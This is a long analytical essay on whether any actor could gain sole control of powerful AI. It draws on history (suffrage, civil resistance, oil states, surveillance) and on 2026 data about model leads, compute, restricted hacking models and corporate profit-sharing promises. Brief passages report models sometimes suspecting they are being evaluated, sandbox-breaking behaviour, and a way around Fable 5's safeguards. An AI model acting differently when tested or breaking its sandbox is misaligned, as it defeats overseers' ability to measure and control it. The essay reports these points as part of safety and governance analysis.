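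The American government has moved quickly. In January 2026 its ocean agency, NOAA, began to let companies apply for exploration and mining rights at the same time. Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump's 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026) reports that The Metals Company applied the next day and increased the area it wanted to mine from about 25,000 to 65,000 square kilometres. Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) reports that in November the company said it expected a decision by mid-December. Commercial deep-sea mining hasn't started anywhere.

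The Seabed Authority has moved much more slowly. It has been working on rules for commercial mining since 2014 and again failed to finish them in July 2026. Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026) reports that members still hadn't settled how to share the benefits and would resume negotiations in March 2027. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that one delegate worried mining might earn the Authority too little money to share.

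The United States never joined the convention, so it isn't breaking a promise. It argues that seabed mining is one of the freedoms of the high seas, as long as miners give reasonable regard to other states' interests. Alberts and Alegría know of no other country that accepts seabed mining applications on its own authority, so the rule may still restrain the states that agreed to it. But a sharing agreement that leaves out one of the most capable parties can't guarantee much, and its members may become less willing to hold back if they see an outsider getting rich.

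The dispute also shows how hard it can be for everyone else to respond. In July 2026 members of the Authority agreed that the situation was grave, but they couldn't agree even to ask an international court for an opinion. At the same meetings, the Authority's council gave another subsidiary of The Metals Company a five-year extension of its exploration contract because it had met the criteria for renewal. Greenpeace complained that the company had used data collected under its international contracts to prepare its American application. If that is right, the company used the shared regime to prepare to leave it, much as a member of a joint AI project might use what it had learned to build its own system.

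Members do have some leverage, because they could forbid their own companies to supply ships or to process and buy the minerals, and Legal 500 warns firms about legal risks in other countries. They also have time to use it, since a mining ship works in the open for years and the American government publishes many of the applications. An AI developer could do the equivalent inside its own data centres before other countries had begun to negotiate a response.

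Nickel and cobalt won't make the United States strong enough to ignore its trading partners, so those partners can still bargain with it after mining begins. But if countries relied on a similar rule for AI, the actor that controlled the AI might no longer need their ships, factories or markets.

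## History: how populations have constrained rulers

Every ruler has depended on other people, but some have needed their own population less than others. If a population can restrain a ruler mainly because the ruler needs it, rulers who needed their population less should have shared less power and been harder to remove.

### Why elites extended the vote

In 1830 at most 3% of people in England could vote, but by 1928 nearly every adult could. Members of the elite approved extending the vote, although they could expect poorer voters to tax them more heavily.

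Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that the rich extended the vote to solve a commitment problem. When the poor threaten to revolt, the rich can offer them money, but the rich will probably stop paying once the danger has passed. The vote is a more believable offer because it lets the poor set taxes themselves in later years.

Suppose poor people earn 10 a year, or 15 in a year when the elite pays them as much as it can. A revolution would destroy part of the economy but still leave them with 13 a year. They value income 10% less for each year they have to wait for it. If they revolt only when conditions are right, the elite will pay them extra only in years when they might revolt.

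| What the poor get | Value to them |
|---|---|
| **The vote** | 150 |
| **A revolution** | 130 |
| **Payments, if revolt is possible in 80% of later years** | 141 |
| **Payments, if revolt is possible in 20% of later years** | 114 |

Payments from the elite prevent a revolution only if revolt is possible in more than about 56% of later years. If revolt is possible less often than that, the elite has to extend the vote to the rest of the population.

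This surprisingly implies that a permanently well-organised working class may be less likely to win the vote, because its constant threat makes promises of money believable. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, introduced a welfare state in the nineteenth century but didn't become a full democracy until 1919. Przeworski (2009) objects in *Conquered or Granted?* that Germany gave most men the vote when it unified, and that its early welfare programmes redistributed very little.

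The model also assumes that elites can't take the vote back, but in France they did. The revolution of 1848 led to universal male suffrage, but new restrictions in 1850 took the vote from 2.8 million men, and Louis Napoleon seized power the next year.

The model also assumes that a revolution always succeeds if people attempt it when conditions are right, and this assumption matters more for AI. In years when a revolution couldn't succeed, the elite shares nothing. A controller with an automated army might never face a year when one could succeed, and so would have no reason in the model to share anything.

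### Riots, petitions and mistakes

Nobody can directly measure how much a government fears revolution, so Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, counted revolutionary events in other European countries between 1820 and 1938. They reasoned that a revolution in a neighboring country might frighten a government. Each additional event was associated with a rise of about two percentage points in the share of men who could vote, and with 75% higher odds of a major reform. The association was stronger when the revolution was nearby.

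Revolutions can spread democratic ideas as well as fear. Aidt and Jensen tried to account for this by counting the liberal writers in each country, a crude measure of how far ideas had spread, and the link remained. They also found that the link was weaker in more unequal countries, where the elite had more to lose from democracy. That is discouraging, because someone who controlled a powerful AI would have a great deal to lose.

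Earl Grey, the prime minister who sponsored Britain's Great Reform Act of 1832, said his aim was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, mapped 2,818 riots by farm labourers in 1830 and 1831. Candidates who favoured reform gained more support in places near the riots. By the study's lowest estimate, the riots explain about half of the reformers' overall gain in the 1831 election.

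The labourers got nothing directly from the act. It raised the electorate only from 2–3% of the English population to 4–6%, and farm labourers were not among the new voters. So people who frighten an elite may win concessions for someone else.

Peaceful pressure may have mattered more than violence in Parliament, where the reform bill survived its most dangerous vote in March 1831 by 302 to 301. In *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, Aidt and Franck examined how each member voted and found that petitions and public meetings had more influence than violence. Urban unrest had some effect, but they detected none from rural riots. This is compatible with the election result, because voters near the riots had seen the violence themselves, while most members didn't live in the places they represented. Some members also voted for reform because their areas stood to gain seats.

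Many rulers didn't choose to share power. *Democracy by mistake* (Treisman, 2020) examined up to 316 transitions to democracy since 1800. Depending on how one defines a transition, theories in which rulers deliberately share power fitted 22–39% of cases, while a ruler's mistake probably contributed in 67–85%. For example, Chile's dictator Augusto Pinochet overestimated his popularity and lost a referendum, and Argentina's Leopoldo Galtieri began a war he expected to win.

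Treisman relied on his own judgement of each case. He also studied only transitions that happened, so he can't say how often rulers made similar mistakes and survived. But if he is right about the general pattern, good advice from an AI might keep a controller in power by preventing some of these errors. It would help less if the controller were too arrogant to take it.

Rulers may also have granted the vote in exchange for military service. If so, robot armies would remove one of the original reasons for democracy. The evidence for this exchange is fairly weak. Przeworski found that the size of a country's army never helped predict when it extended the vote, although Aidt and Jensen found some evidence that wars led to reform. Losing soldiers who can refuse orders therefore seems a greater danger than ending the government's need for recruits.

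Elites sometimes extend the vote without any threat of revolt. Teele (2020), in *Women & the Vote*, found that in 44% of countries where women won the vote, they won it gradually, after some men already had it. In these cases, politicians tended to support reform if they faced competition and expected women to vote for their party. Acemoglu and Robinson agree that fear of revolution doesn't explain women's suffrage. This is encouraging for countries with several powerful parties, but someone who controlled a powerful AI and faced no elections would have no use for new voters.

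### When soldiers stop obeying

The best-known data on resistance come from Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011). They studied 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or secede. About a hundred were mainly nonviolent, and 53% of those succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones.

Chenoweth and Stephan think nonviolent campaigns did better largely because more people could join them. The average nonviolent campaign had about 200,000 participants, roughly four times as many as the average violent one. A large and varied crowd can do more damage to the economy by refusing to work. It is also more likely to include soldiers' friends and relatives, which makes soldiers less willing to shoot.

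In the Philippines in 1986, huge crowds surrounded two military camps where officers had rebelled against President Marcos. Troops sent to attack the camps refused to fire on the crowds, and Marcos fled within days. In Burma in 1988, the army stayed loyal and killed thousands of protesters, and the generals kept power.

Members of the security forces defected in about half of the successful nonviolent campaigns. If none of those campaigns could have won without the defections, the success rate would have been about 26% instead of 53% had security forces never defected. The effect could be smaller, because some of these campaigns might have won anyway. It could also be larger, because some rulers probably resigned without giving an order they expected their soldiers to disobey.

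Soldiers who abandon a ruler may take power themselves instead of giving it to the public. In October 2025, an elite army unit in Madagascar joined protesters against the government. The president fled, and the unit's commander became head of state.

Campaigns have become much less successful recently. Chenoweth gives figures for the 2010s in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020):

| | Nonviolent campaigns that succeeded | Violent campaigns that succeeded |
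|---|---|---|
| **1900–2006** | 53% | 26% |
| **2010–2019** | Under 34% | 8% |

The success rate of violent campaigns fell even more, so a general move away from nonviolence can't be the whole explanation. Governments may have become better at defeating opponents of every kind. But Chenoweth emphasises changes in the movements themselves. Peak participation in the average nonviolent campaign fell from 2.7% of the population in the 1990s to 1.3% in the 2010s. Movements also came to rely more on street demonstrations, which are easier to organise online than a long strike but put less economic pressure on a ruler.

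### Problems with the numbers

Critics argue that the data make nonviolence look more effective than it is. A peaceful movement that the police crush in its first week may never become large enough to count as a campaign. If 53 out of 100 nonviolent campaigns succeeded, adding 50 missing failures would lower the success rate to 35%, and adding about 100 would lower it to the 26% recorded for violent campaigns. Researchers have probably missed some failed violent campaigns too.

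The line between violent and nonviolent campaigns is also blurry. Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley pointed out in *Sticks, Stones, and Molotov Cocktails* (2018) that many supposedly nonviolent movements included people who threw stones or burned buildings. They found that riots were associated with political liberalisation in countries that were not yet democracies. So the data are better evidence that mass participation matters than that perfect discipline does.

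Cause and effect are also hard to separate. People may choose peaceful methods where the ruler already looks weak or the army looks unreliable. The success of those campaigns would then partly reflect the ruler's weakness.

This problem also affects the "3.5% rule". Chenoweth noticed that no campaign in the original data had failed if at least 3.5% of the population took part at its peak. Few campaigns have been that large, and many people join only when a ruler already seems likely to fall. Activists often treat 3.5% as a target, but a movement that got that many people onto the streets for an afternoon wouldn't necessarily have the organisation or support that earlier movements of that size had.

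Chenoweth calls the rule a rule of thumb, and later acknowledged exceptions. One is Bahrain, where an uprising that began in 2011 failed even though more than 6% of the population joined it. Most of the protesters belonged to the Shia majority, while the Sunni monarchy had recruited many of its police and soldiers from abroad. Oil and gas provided most of its revenue, and Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates sent forces to support it. The monarchy therefore needed the protesters' labour and loyalty much less than most governments do. This is only one case, but it is consistent with the idea that people's leverage depends on how much the ruler needs them.

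### Governments funded by oil

The closest historical parallel to a government funded by AI is one funded by oil, and political scientists disagree about whether oil wealth makes countries less democratic, an effect known as the "resource curse". Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Ross suggested that oil lets governments keep taxes low, buy support and pay for repression. Oil may also bring wealth without the education and specialised jobs that help people organise.

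Countries with a lot of oil differ from other countries in many ways, though. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tried to avoid this problem in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) by following each country over a long period, often starting before it had any oil. They found that countries did not generally become less democratic as their resource income grew.

Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that for much of this history, foreign companies kept most of the profits. In the 1970s, governments in many developing countries nationalised their oil industries or took a much larger share. Andersen and Ross found that oil became an obstacle to democracy only after that.

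This seems to be the better reading, although other things also changed around the 1970s and are hard to rule out as causes. If this reading is right, the effect of AI revenue on democracy will depend on whether governments or AI companies keep most of the money.

Norway shows that oil doesn't have to lead to autocracy. It had parliamentary government by 1884, and women could vote by 1913. When companies found a large oil field off its coast in 1969, Norway already had competing parties, independent courts and a capable civil service. The government taxed the oil companies heavily, and it later created a public fund to save much of the money. If politicians had tried to keep the money for themselves, their opponents could have exposed them and voters could have removed them.

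Norwegians won the vote and built these institutions before their government was rich from oil, when leaders still needed the population. The order mattered because a ruler who gets the money first can use it to prevent institutions from forming, as the Gulf monarchies have mostly done.

But Norway is weaker evidence about AI than it looks, because most Norwegians work outside the oil industry and the government still relies on their taxes. Its institutions have never had to restrain a government that could do without those taxes. Elections also don't always protect a country from the political effects of oil money. Venezuela had been a democracy for four decades when voters elected Hugo Chávez in 1998, and high oil prices later helped him win support while he weakened the courts and other checks on his power.

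Oil-funded governments have also depended on the people who produce the oil. During the Iranian revolution in 1978, strikes by oil workers cut production from about 6 million barrels a day to about 1.5 million, depriving the Shah of revenue as his authority collapsed. Venezuelan oil workers went on strike against Chávez in December 2002, and production collapsed there too, but the government dismissed more than 18,000 employees, restored much of the output with other workers, and survived.

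### Surveillance and protest

Facial recognition may reduce how often a government needs soldiers. Martin Beraja and colleagues tested this in *AI-tocracy* (2023), using data on unrest and government contracts across China. After local unrest, authorities bought more facial-recognition AI. Unrest was later lower in places that had bought more.

Beraja and colleagues used the weather to test whether facial-recognition AI suppresses protests, because a simple comparison could mislead if places bought cameras just as their protests were about to fade anyway. People are more likely to protest in good weather, but good weather increased unrest less where authorities had bought more facial-recognition AI. This makes it more likely that the technology suppressed protests. However, the data on unrest came from news reports, so censorship could have hidden some protests.

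Surveillance might also lead a government to provide fewer benefits. Xu Xu argued in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021) that rulers often provide benefits to everyone because they don't know who might rebel. If they can identify their most determined opponents, arresting them may take fewer resources than providing those benefits. Xu compared Chinese counties that introduced digital surveillance at different times. After introducing it, counties spent more on public security and arrested more activists, but provided fewer public goods.

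This result suggests that a controller that could afford generous payments to everyone might have less reason to make them once it could find the few people likely to organise resistance. Xu's evidence comes from one authoritarian country, where local officials also answer to the national government, so the effect could differ elsewhere.

Governments can also provoke people by controlling communication too obviously. In September 2025, Nepal's government blocked most major social media platforms. Large protests followed, driven by anger about corruption as well as the ban, and police killed at least 19 people on the first day. The prime minister resigned the next day. Quietly identifying organisers may be safer for a ruler than a ban that everyone notices, so Nepal's example does not fully offset the concern raised by the Chinese results.

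### When rulers replaced their own people

All of these rulers needed human soldiers and officials. The data can show that people often had less influence when a government had other sources of money or could watch them more closely, but not what would happen if a ruler needed nobody. Even if that relationship was fairly steady in the past, it could change abruptly before a ruler reached that point, as it does in the example of the ten commanders once AI has replaced three of them.

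For the same reason, the decline in campaigns' success rate since 2010 can't be used as a forecast. Better surveillance might be part of the cause, but so might smaller movements or the fact that the weakest dictatorships had already fallen. In any of these cases, the trend wouldn't show how quickly automation would reduce people's remaining leverage.

History partly shows what happens when rulers try to stop depending on their own subjects. Medieval Egypt's sultans bought enslaved boys from distant regions and trained them as soldiers, called Mamluks, partly because the boys had no local families or allies. In 1250 the Mamluks killed the sultan and soon ruled Egypt themselves. The Ottoman sultans built a similar force, the Janissaries, who overthrew and killed Osman II in 1622 after he apparently planned to replace them.

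In both cases the rulers needed their ordinary subjects less but came to depend on the people who replaced those subjects. AI would break this pattern only if it didn't turn against its owner and the owner didn't need the people who built and maintained it.

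## Observation: how close any actor is to sole control

Public measures suggest that nobody was close to sole control of the most capable AI in November 2026, when three American companies had models of similar strength. On an index run by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 62 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 60, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026).

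OpenAI's previous flagship, GPT-6 Astra, scored about 57. Two rivals overtook it within eleven weeks of its release in early September. By then OpenAI was also selling GPT-6.2 Sol, which was about as strong, for roughly a sixth of the cost per task.

How the models rank depends on the test. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2 on a test of multistep professional work.

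### How long a lead lasts

The research organisation Epoch AI combines more than fifty tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year from March 2023, far longer than any later model. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top model has changed 17 times since February 2024, and that the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks. Globaia, which charts Epoch's data, counts only 12 changes between companies, presumably because it leaves out cases in which a company's new model overtook its own earlier one.

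| | Typical gap | Period |
|---|---|---|
| **Leading model's time at the top** | 7 weeks (median) | Since February 2024 |
| **Open-weight models behind closed ones** | 4 months (average) | Since January 2026 |
| **Chinese models behind American ones** | 7 months (average, range 4–14) | Since 2023 |

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so nobody can take it back once it is released. The Chinese company Moonshot released the open-weight Kimi K2.6 in April 2026, and it scored 151.6. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had beaten that score five months earlier. The strongest open-weight models in Epoch AI's table are Chinese, so China's lag in early 2026 was probably shorter than its seven-month average.

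These lags are rough estimates. The open-weight models trailed by 8 points on average, which would take about seven months to gain at the index's usual pace of 14 points a year, instead of four. Some changes in the lead may also be noise, since Epoch's uncertainty ranges for GPT-5.5 (155–166) and Claude Opus 4.7 (153–164) overlap.

The lag in months is a better measure of the top model's lead than the percentage gap in scores on Epoch's index, because the index has no natural zero. If Epoch added 1,000 points to every score, the percentage gap would almost vanish without any model changing. The economist DeLong uses the percentage gap in *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI*, where he suggests that AI is no longer a winner-take-all business if the gap has really shrunk from 26% to 6%.

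### What public rankings miss

Rankings cover models that outsiders can test, and a company may have a better one that they can't. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI officials said that the unreleased Astra was significantly more capable than the company's best public model, according to CNA's *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails*. In November, a start-up announced a mathematical proof that it said it had found with an undisclosed Anthropic model. Denar's *Anthropic шокираше* reports that Anthropic neither confirmed nor denied that the model was Fable 5.2.

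Suppose two companies seem level, but one releases each model as soon as it is ready and the other waits six months. The second company is six months ahead, or about 7 points on Epoch's index. Public rankings would not show this lead, which is nearly as large as the gap between open-weight and closed models.

Tests may also understate what a model can do if the model behaves differently when tested. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports Anthropic's finding that its newest models said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being evaluated.

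### Who has the computing power

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power the five leading developers were using at the end of 2025, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip:

| | Median estimate | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| **Google DeepMind** | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| **Anthropic** | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
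| **Meta Superintelligence Labs** | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| **SpaceXAI** | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

OpenAI had about 28% of the five developers' total, and most of the world's AI computing power probably went to other uses.

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of this hardware. They rent it from cloud companies, some of which also compete with them. Anthropic, for instance, rents from both Google and SpaceX. A cloud company could cut off an AI company that it feared was about to dominate everyone, so neither OpenAI nor Anthropic yet has the independence that sole control would require. But the cloud company would have to recognise the danger in time and give up a very large customer.

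Epoch AI finds that five American cloud companies owned 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google holds about a quarter of the AI computing power sold since 2022, and about three quarters of Google's share comes from chips it designed itself, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*. That probably makes Google the hardest developer for suppliers to constrain. But having the most chips doesn't guarantee having the best model, since Google was third on Artificial Analysis's index.

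The division between countries is more lopsided. Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography*, which uses Epoch's data on 482 groups of chips, puts 77.6% of the measured capacity in the United States and 10.8% in China. China can't easily make up the difference with domestic chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Other countries have almost no part in training the most capable models.

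These figures are incomplete too. The map leaves out chips whose location is unknown, and Epoch AI's ownership estimates for China exclude smuggled chips.

A sevenfold American advantage in computing power has so far come with a lead of only several months. The lead is not larger partly because competing American companies divide the chips among themselves and use many of them to serve customers. OpenAI split its computing power about evenly between customers and research in 2025. Chips could matter much more if AI systems did most of the research, because the number of chips would then determine how many researchers a developer had.

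### Models that only some people could use

The closest anyone has come to sole control is probably a temporary lead in hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic decided a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too dangerous to release to the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to selected companies, including Apple, Google, JPMorgan Chase and Amazon's cloud business. They could then repair important software before attackers had a similar tool.

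Anthropic chose the partners without any agreed public standard for whose systems deserved protection first. The partners included Google, a direct competitor, and many people who never used the model benefited from safer software. But Anthropic alone decided who would get the model, so a government that wanted to check its own hospitals or power grid needed a private American company to agree to help.

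In June Anthropic released a newer model in two versions, Mythos 5 for approved users and Fable 5, with safeguards against misuse, for everyone. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 three days later, after learning of a way around the safeguards. By July Anthropic was again describing Fable 5 as its most capable general-access model.

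This is good evidence that a leading AI company didn't have the final say over its own model. It is less reassuring about governments, because a state that can stop the public from using a model might also be able to keep it for itself.

OpenAI made similar choices. In late June it offered GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners at first (AINews, 2026). Its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, was the first to cross the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, a model at that level can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The Indian Express' *OpenAI's new Astra model can code better* reports that the public version would review code for security problems but refuse to produce a working demonstration of an attack.

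By November both companies had several levels of access:

- Anyone could use Fable 5.2, but when it blocks a dangerous hacking request, an older model answers instead. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply for Mythos 5.2, which is the same model with fewer restrictions.
- OpenAI planned to offer GPT-6.2 Astra with fewer cybersecurity refusals only to a small group that it had approved separately, called Daybreak Red. It also gave a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, to selected security companies and other trusted defenders.

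OpenAI and Anthropic use different tests, so it is hard to say exactly when OpenAI caught up with Mythos Preview. By OpenAI's own threshold, it had probably caught up by early September, which would mean Anthropic's lead lasted about five months or less.

Five months could still be long enough to do great harm. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reports that GPT-6 Cyber helped researchers develop working attacks on 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. An actor who alone had such a model and kept the flaws secret could have broken into computers all over the world. To become a controller, they would also have had to turn those break-ins into lasting power before anyone noticed and repaired the flaws.

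### How a small lead could become decisive

A lead of a few weeks might become decisive if AI sped up AI research. The leading developer would use its best model to build a better one, then use that to build the next. Its rivals could do the same a little later without ever falling further behind in time, but they would fall further behind in ability:

gap in ability = pace of progress × lead in time

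The table shows what a two-month lead would be worth on Epoch's index:

| Pace of progress | Points gained in a year | Gap from a two-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| **Average since September 2024** | 14 | 2.3 |
| **Twice as fast** | 28 | 4.7 |
| **Ten times as fast** | 140 | 23 |

A gap of 23 points is about the distance between GPT-4 and GPT-5, which OpenAI released more than two years apart.

The leader could also lengthen its lead by keeping competitors from using its best AI researchers, which are its own models. Anthropic's *System Card* for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 says that the company limited the model's help with building other frontier models. At first, Anthropic did not show users when this happened. It later changed the safeguard so that an older model answers these requests instead, as with hacking requests.

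Progress would accelerate like this only if AI got better at research faster than the research got harder. Suppose a new generation takes six months to develop, and each generation does research 25% faster than the last. If every generation required the same amount of work, development times would fall to 4.8 months, then 3.8, and so on. In principle, any number of generations would fit into 30 months. But if each generation required 25% more work than the last, development would take six months every time, however good the AI became.

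AI already seems to be speeding up research. Thezvi reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that shortly before Mythos 5.2 came out in November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that AI was making AI research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times faster, and possibly up to 3 times. The estimate was for an internal model stronger than the one Anthropic released, and Denar notes that many uncertainties remain. Anthropic maintains that AI hasn't crossed the company's threshold for dramatically accelerating research, but thezvi thinks that, given METR's estimate, Anthropic has no basis for saying so with confidence.

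OpenAI's statements also point towards faster research. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model OpenAI released that met the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, strongly expects the current pace to lead to AI that increasingly improves its successors, according to Kumari's *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement*. But in September the company wrote that fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today", as quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*.

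A speed-up of 1.9 times isn't enough to make a small lead decisive. Even if it doubled the pace of the whole index, a two-month lead would be worth less than 5 points. The speed-up would have to keep growing with each generation, and there was no clear sign of that. Epoch AI found that the top score had risen in a straight line since September 2024, while developers came to use AI much more in their own research.

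The newest scores may be somewhat above that line. Globaia puts the record at 174, while a rise of 14 points a year from GPT-5's score of 150 in August 2025 would have reached only about 168 by the end of November 2026. The difference is about five months of progress at that rate and could be an early sign of acceleration. But it is no larger than the uncertainty in a single model's score, and one or two strong models can't establish a new trend.

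### Limits of chips, power and secrecy

Faster researchers may still have to wait for computers. If half the time needed to develop a model goes to experiments and training runs that AI can't shorten, even infinitely fast researchers could only double the pace of development. AI might find ways to learn more from each experiment, which would raise this limit but probably not remove it.

Leading developers can't keep increasing their share of the world's chips forever. Suppose a developer has 10% of them and quadruples its supply every year, while the world's supply triples. After eight years it would have all of them, and from then on it could grow only as fast as chip production. Epoch AI expects a milder version of this slowdown to affect the leading developers within a few years. Avoiding it would require investment to accelerate further, when spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching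 $1 trillion a year.

The same limits affect the argument that one company or country could outgrow the rest. The argument has some force, because better models bring in revenue that pays for more chips and even better models. China's six leading AI firms together earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. But a country would have to expand its factories, mines and power stations as well as its software. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) summarises an essay by JS Denain and Anson Ho, who argue that predictions of automated research quickly transforming the physical world often lack serious analysis of how hard the new technologies would be to build. Their criticism means that a lead in AI research could take years to become a similar lead in steel or weapons, though it doesn't rule out rapid growth.

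Rivals can also copy the leader through *distillation*, which means training their own models on the outputs of a better one. Anthropic and OpenAI both described defences against this in November. Copying has probably helped to keep leads short, but it may not do so indefinitely. At the average pace of progress, a copier four months behind today trails by less than 5 points. If progress became ten times faster and copying didn't speed up, the same four months would be a gap of 47 points.

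Distillation also requires access to the better model. A developer could make it difficult by keeping its best model secret, but would lose the revenue from selling it. Rivals would then have to rediscover its methods, hire its staff or steal its weights. If China obtained the weights of the best American model, it could match the model's abilities immediately but might only be able to run far fewer copies.

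### Signs that sole control was near

Sole control would be a greater worry if the leader's advantage in months grew while progress also sped up. If the advantage and the speed of progress both doubled, the gap in ability would quadruple. A long stay at the top of a ranking wouldn't be enough to show that an actor is close to sole control, since GPT-4 led for a year and then lost its place.

Another sign would be a single developer's research speeding up more with each generation of models, without a matching increase in its chips or a similar speed-up at its rivals. A developer might also stop selling its best model even though sales could earn it a lot. There can be innocent reasons for this, as with Mythos Preview, but it could mean that the model had become more valuable for building its successor than for sale.

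The most important change would be if the leader needed less from others. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 when the US government told it to, and it runs its models largely on rented chips. A developer that owned its chips and power supply, and could defend them against its own government, would be much closer to sole control. So would a government with an AI project that no court, legislature or allied country could stop.

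Most of these changes would happen inside companies or secret government projects, so outsiders would need to test unreleased models and measure how much they speed up research, as METR has begun to do at Anthropic. If a leading developer ended that access while its internal models were improving quickly, that would itself be a warning.

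## Observation: what became of promises to share and to hold back

A promise to share or hold back is most informative once keeping it means giving up something valuable. OpenAI made such promises years before it had anything valuable to share, so its record covers the years before and after they became hard to keep.

In 2017 OpenAI was a small nonprofit laboratory whose founders were discussing whether to set up a company to raise more money. Elon Musk, then its main funder, wanted initial control of the company and said he would give it up later. Ilya Sutskever, another founder, replied in an email that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship", and that it would be a bad idea to create a structure that let Musk become a dictator if he chose to. Even people working for the same charity ran into the commitment problem. The talks failed, and Musk left the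 board in early 2018.

OpenAI's 2018 charter promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. But OpenAI would judge for itself whether a rival met these conditions. It has kept competing with Anthropic, and outsiders can't easily show that this breaks the promise.

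### The cap on OpenAI's profits

In 2019 OpenAI created a company under the nonprofit's control and limited what investors could earn from it. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. For example, if a $10 million investment would otherwise have paid $5 billion, the investor would get $1 billion and the nonprofit would get $4 billion.

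Fortune reported in 2023 that Microsoft could earn up to $92 billion from OpenAI, and other investors and employees about $150 billion, for a total cap of roughly $240 billion. The table compares those caps with the 26% stake the nonprofit received when OpenAI abolished the caps in October 2025. It ignores any later dilution of that stake and the small share the nonprofit would have received before investors reached their caps.

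| Total profits paid out | Nonprofit's share under the caps | Nonprofit's share with a 26% stake |
|---|---|---|
| **$240 billion** | $0 | $62 billion |
| **$1 trillion** | $760 billion | $260 billion |
| **$10 trillion** | $9.76 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The nonprofit does better with the stake if total profits stay below about $325 billion, and much worse if OpenAI earns as much as a controller of transformative AI might. The nonprofit also received a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years, though OpenAI didn't announce how many.

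Altman explained in May 2025 that the cap had made sense when it looked as if there might be one dominant AGI effort, but not in a world with many great AGI companies. This is a reasonable description of the market, but the cap was a kind of insurance, and a low apparent risk of disaster is a weak reason to cancel cheap insurance. The cap had become expensive, however, because investors wanted ordinary shares. SoftBank could cut its promised investment from up to $40 billion to $20 billion if OpenAI didn't restructure by the end of 2025.

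The public authorities that intervened protected control of OpenAI better than they protected the sharing of its profits. OpenAI had planned to end the nonprofit's control as well, and reversed that decision after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Under the conditions they secured:

- The nonprofit appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- The nonprofit's safety committee can stop the release of a model.
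- On safety questions, the directors may consider only OpenAI's mission and not the shareholders' profits.

Neither attorney general required OpenAI to keep the cap. In March 2025 a federal judge also declined to block the restructuring while Musk's lawsuit went ahead.

The attorneys general can take OpenAI to court if it breaks these conditions, an outside check that most of the promises below lack. But enforcement depends on officials noticing a violation, and most of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the company's board when the restructuring took effect.

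### Anthropic's trust and its fund

Anthropic never capped its investors' returns. It created a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members own no shares in the company and would eventually choose most of its board, as Kantrowitz (2023) reported in *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity (And Its Own Untraditional Board)*. The trust could replace directors who put profit ahead of safety, but it doesn't entitle anyone outside the company to money or a vote. Under the rules Anthropic published in 2023, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without its members' consent.

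Anthropic came closer to sharing its gains in October 2026, when it announced that it would commit 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund. The fund could give money to nonprofits, pay groups of people directly and help workers displaced by AI. Anthropic's market value was about $1.3 trillion in late November, so 5% would be worth around $65 billion. Anthropic also said that about 20% of its shares would go to public purposes, counting its founders' pledges and a programme that matches employees' donations, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*.

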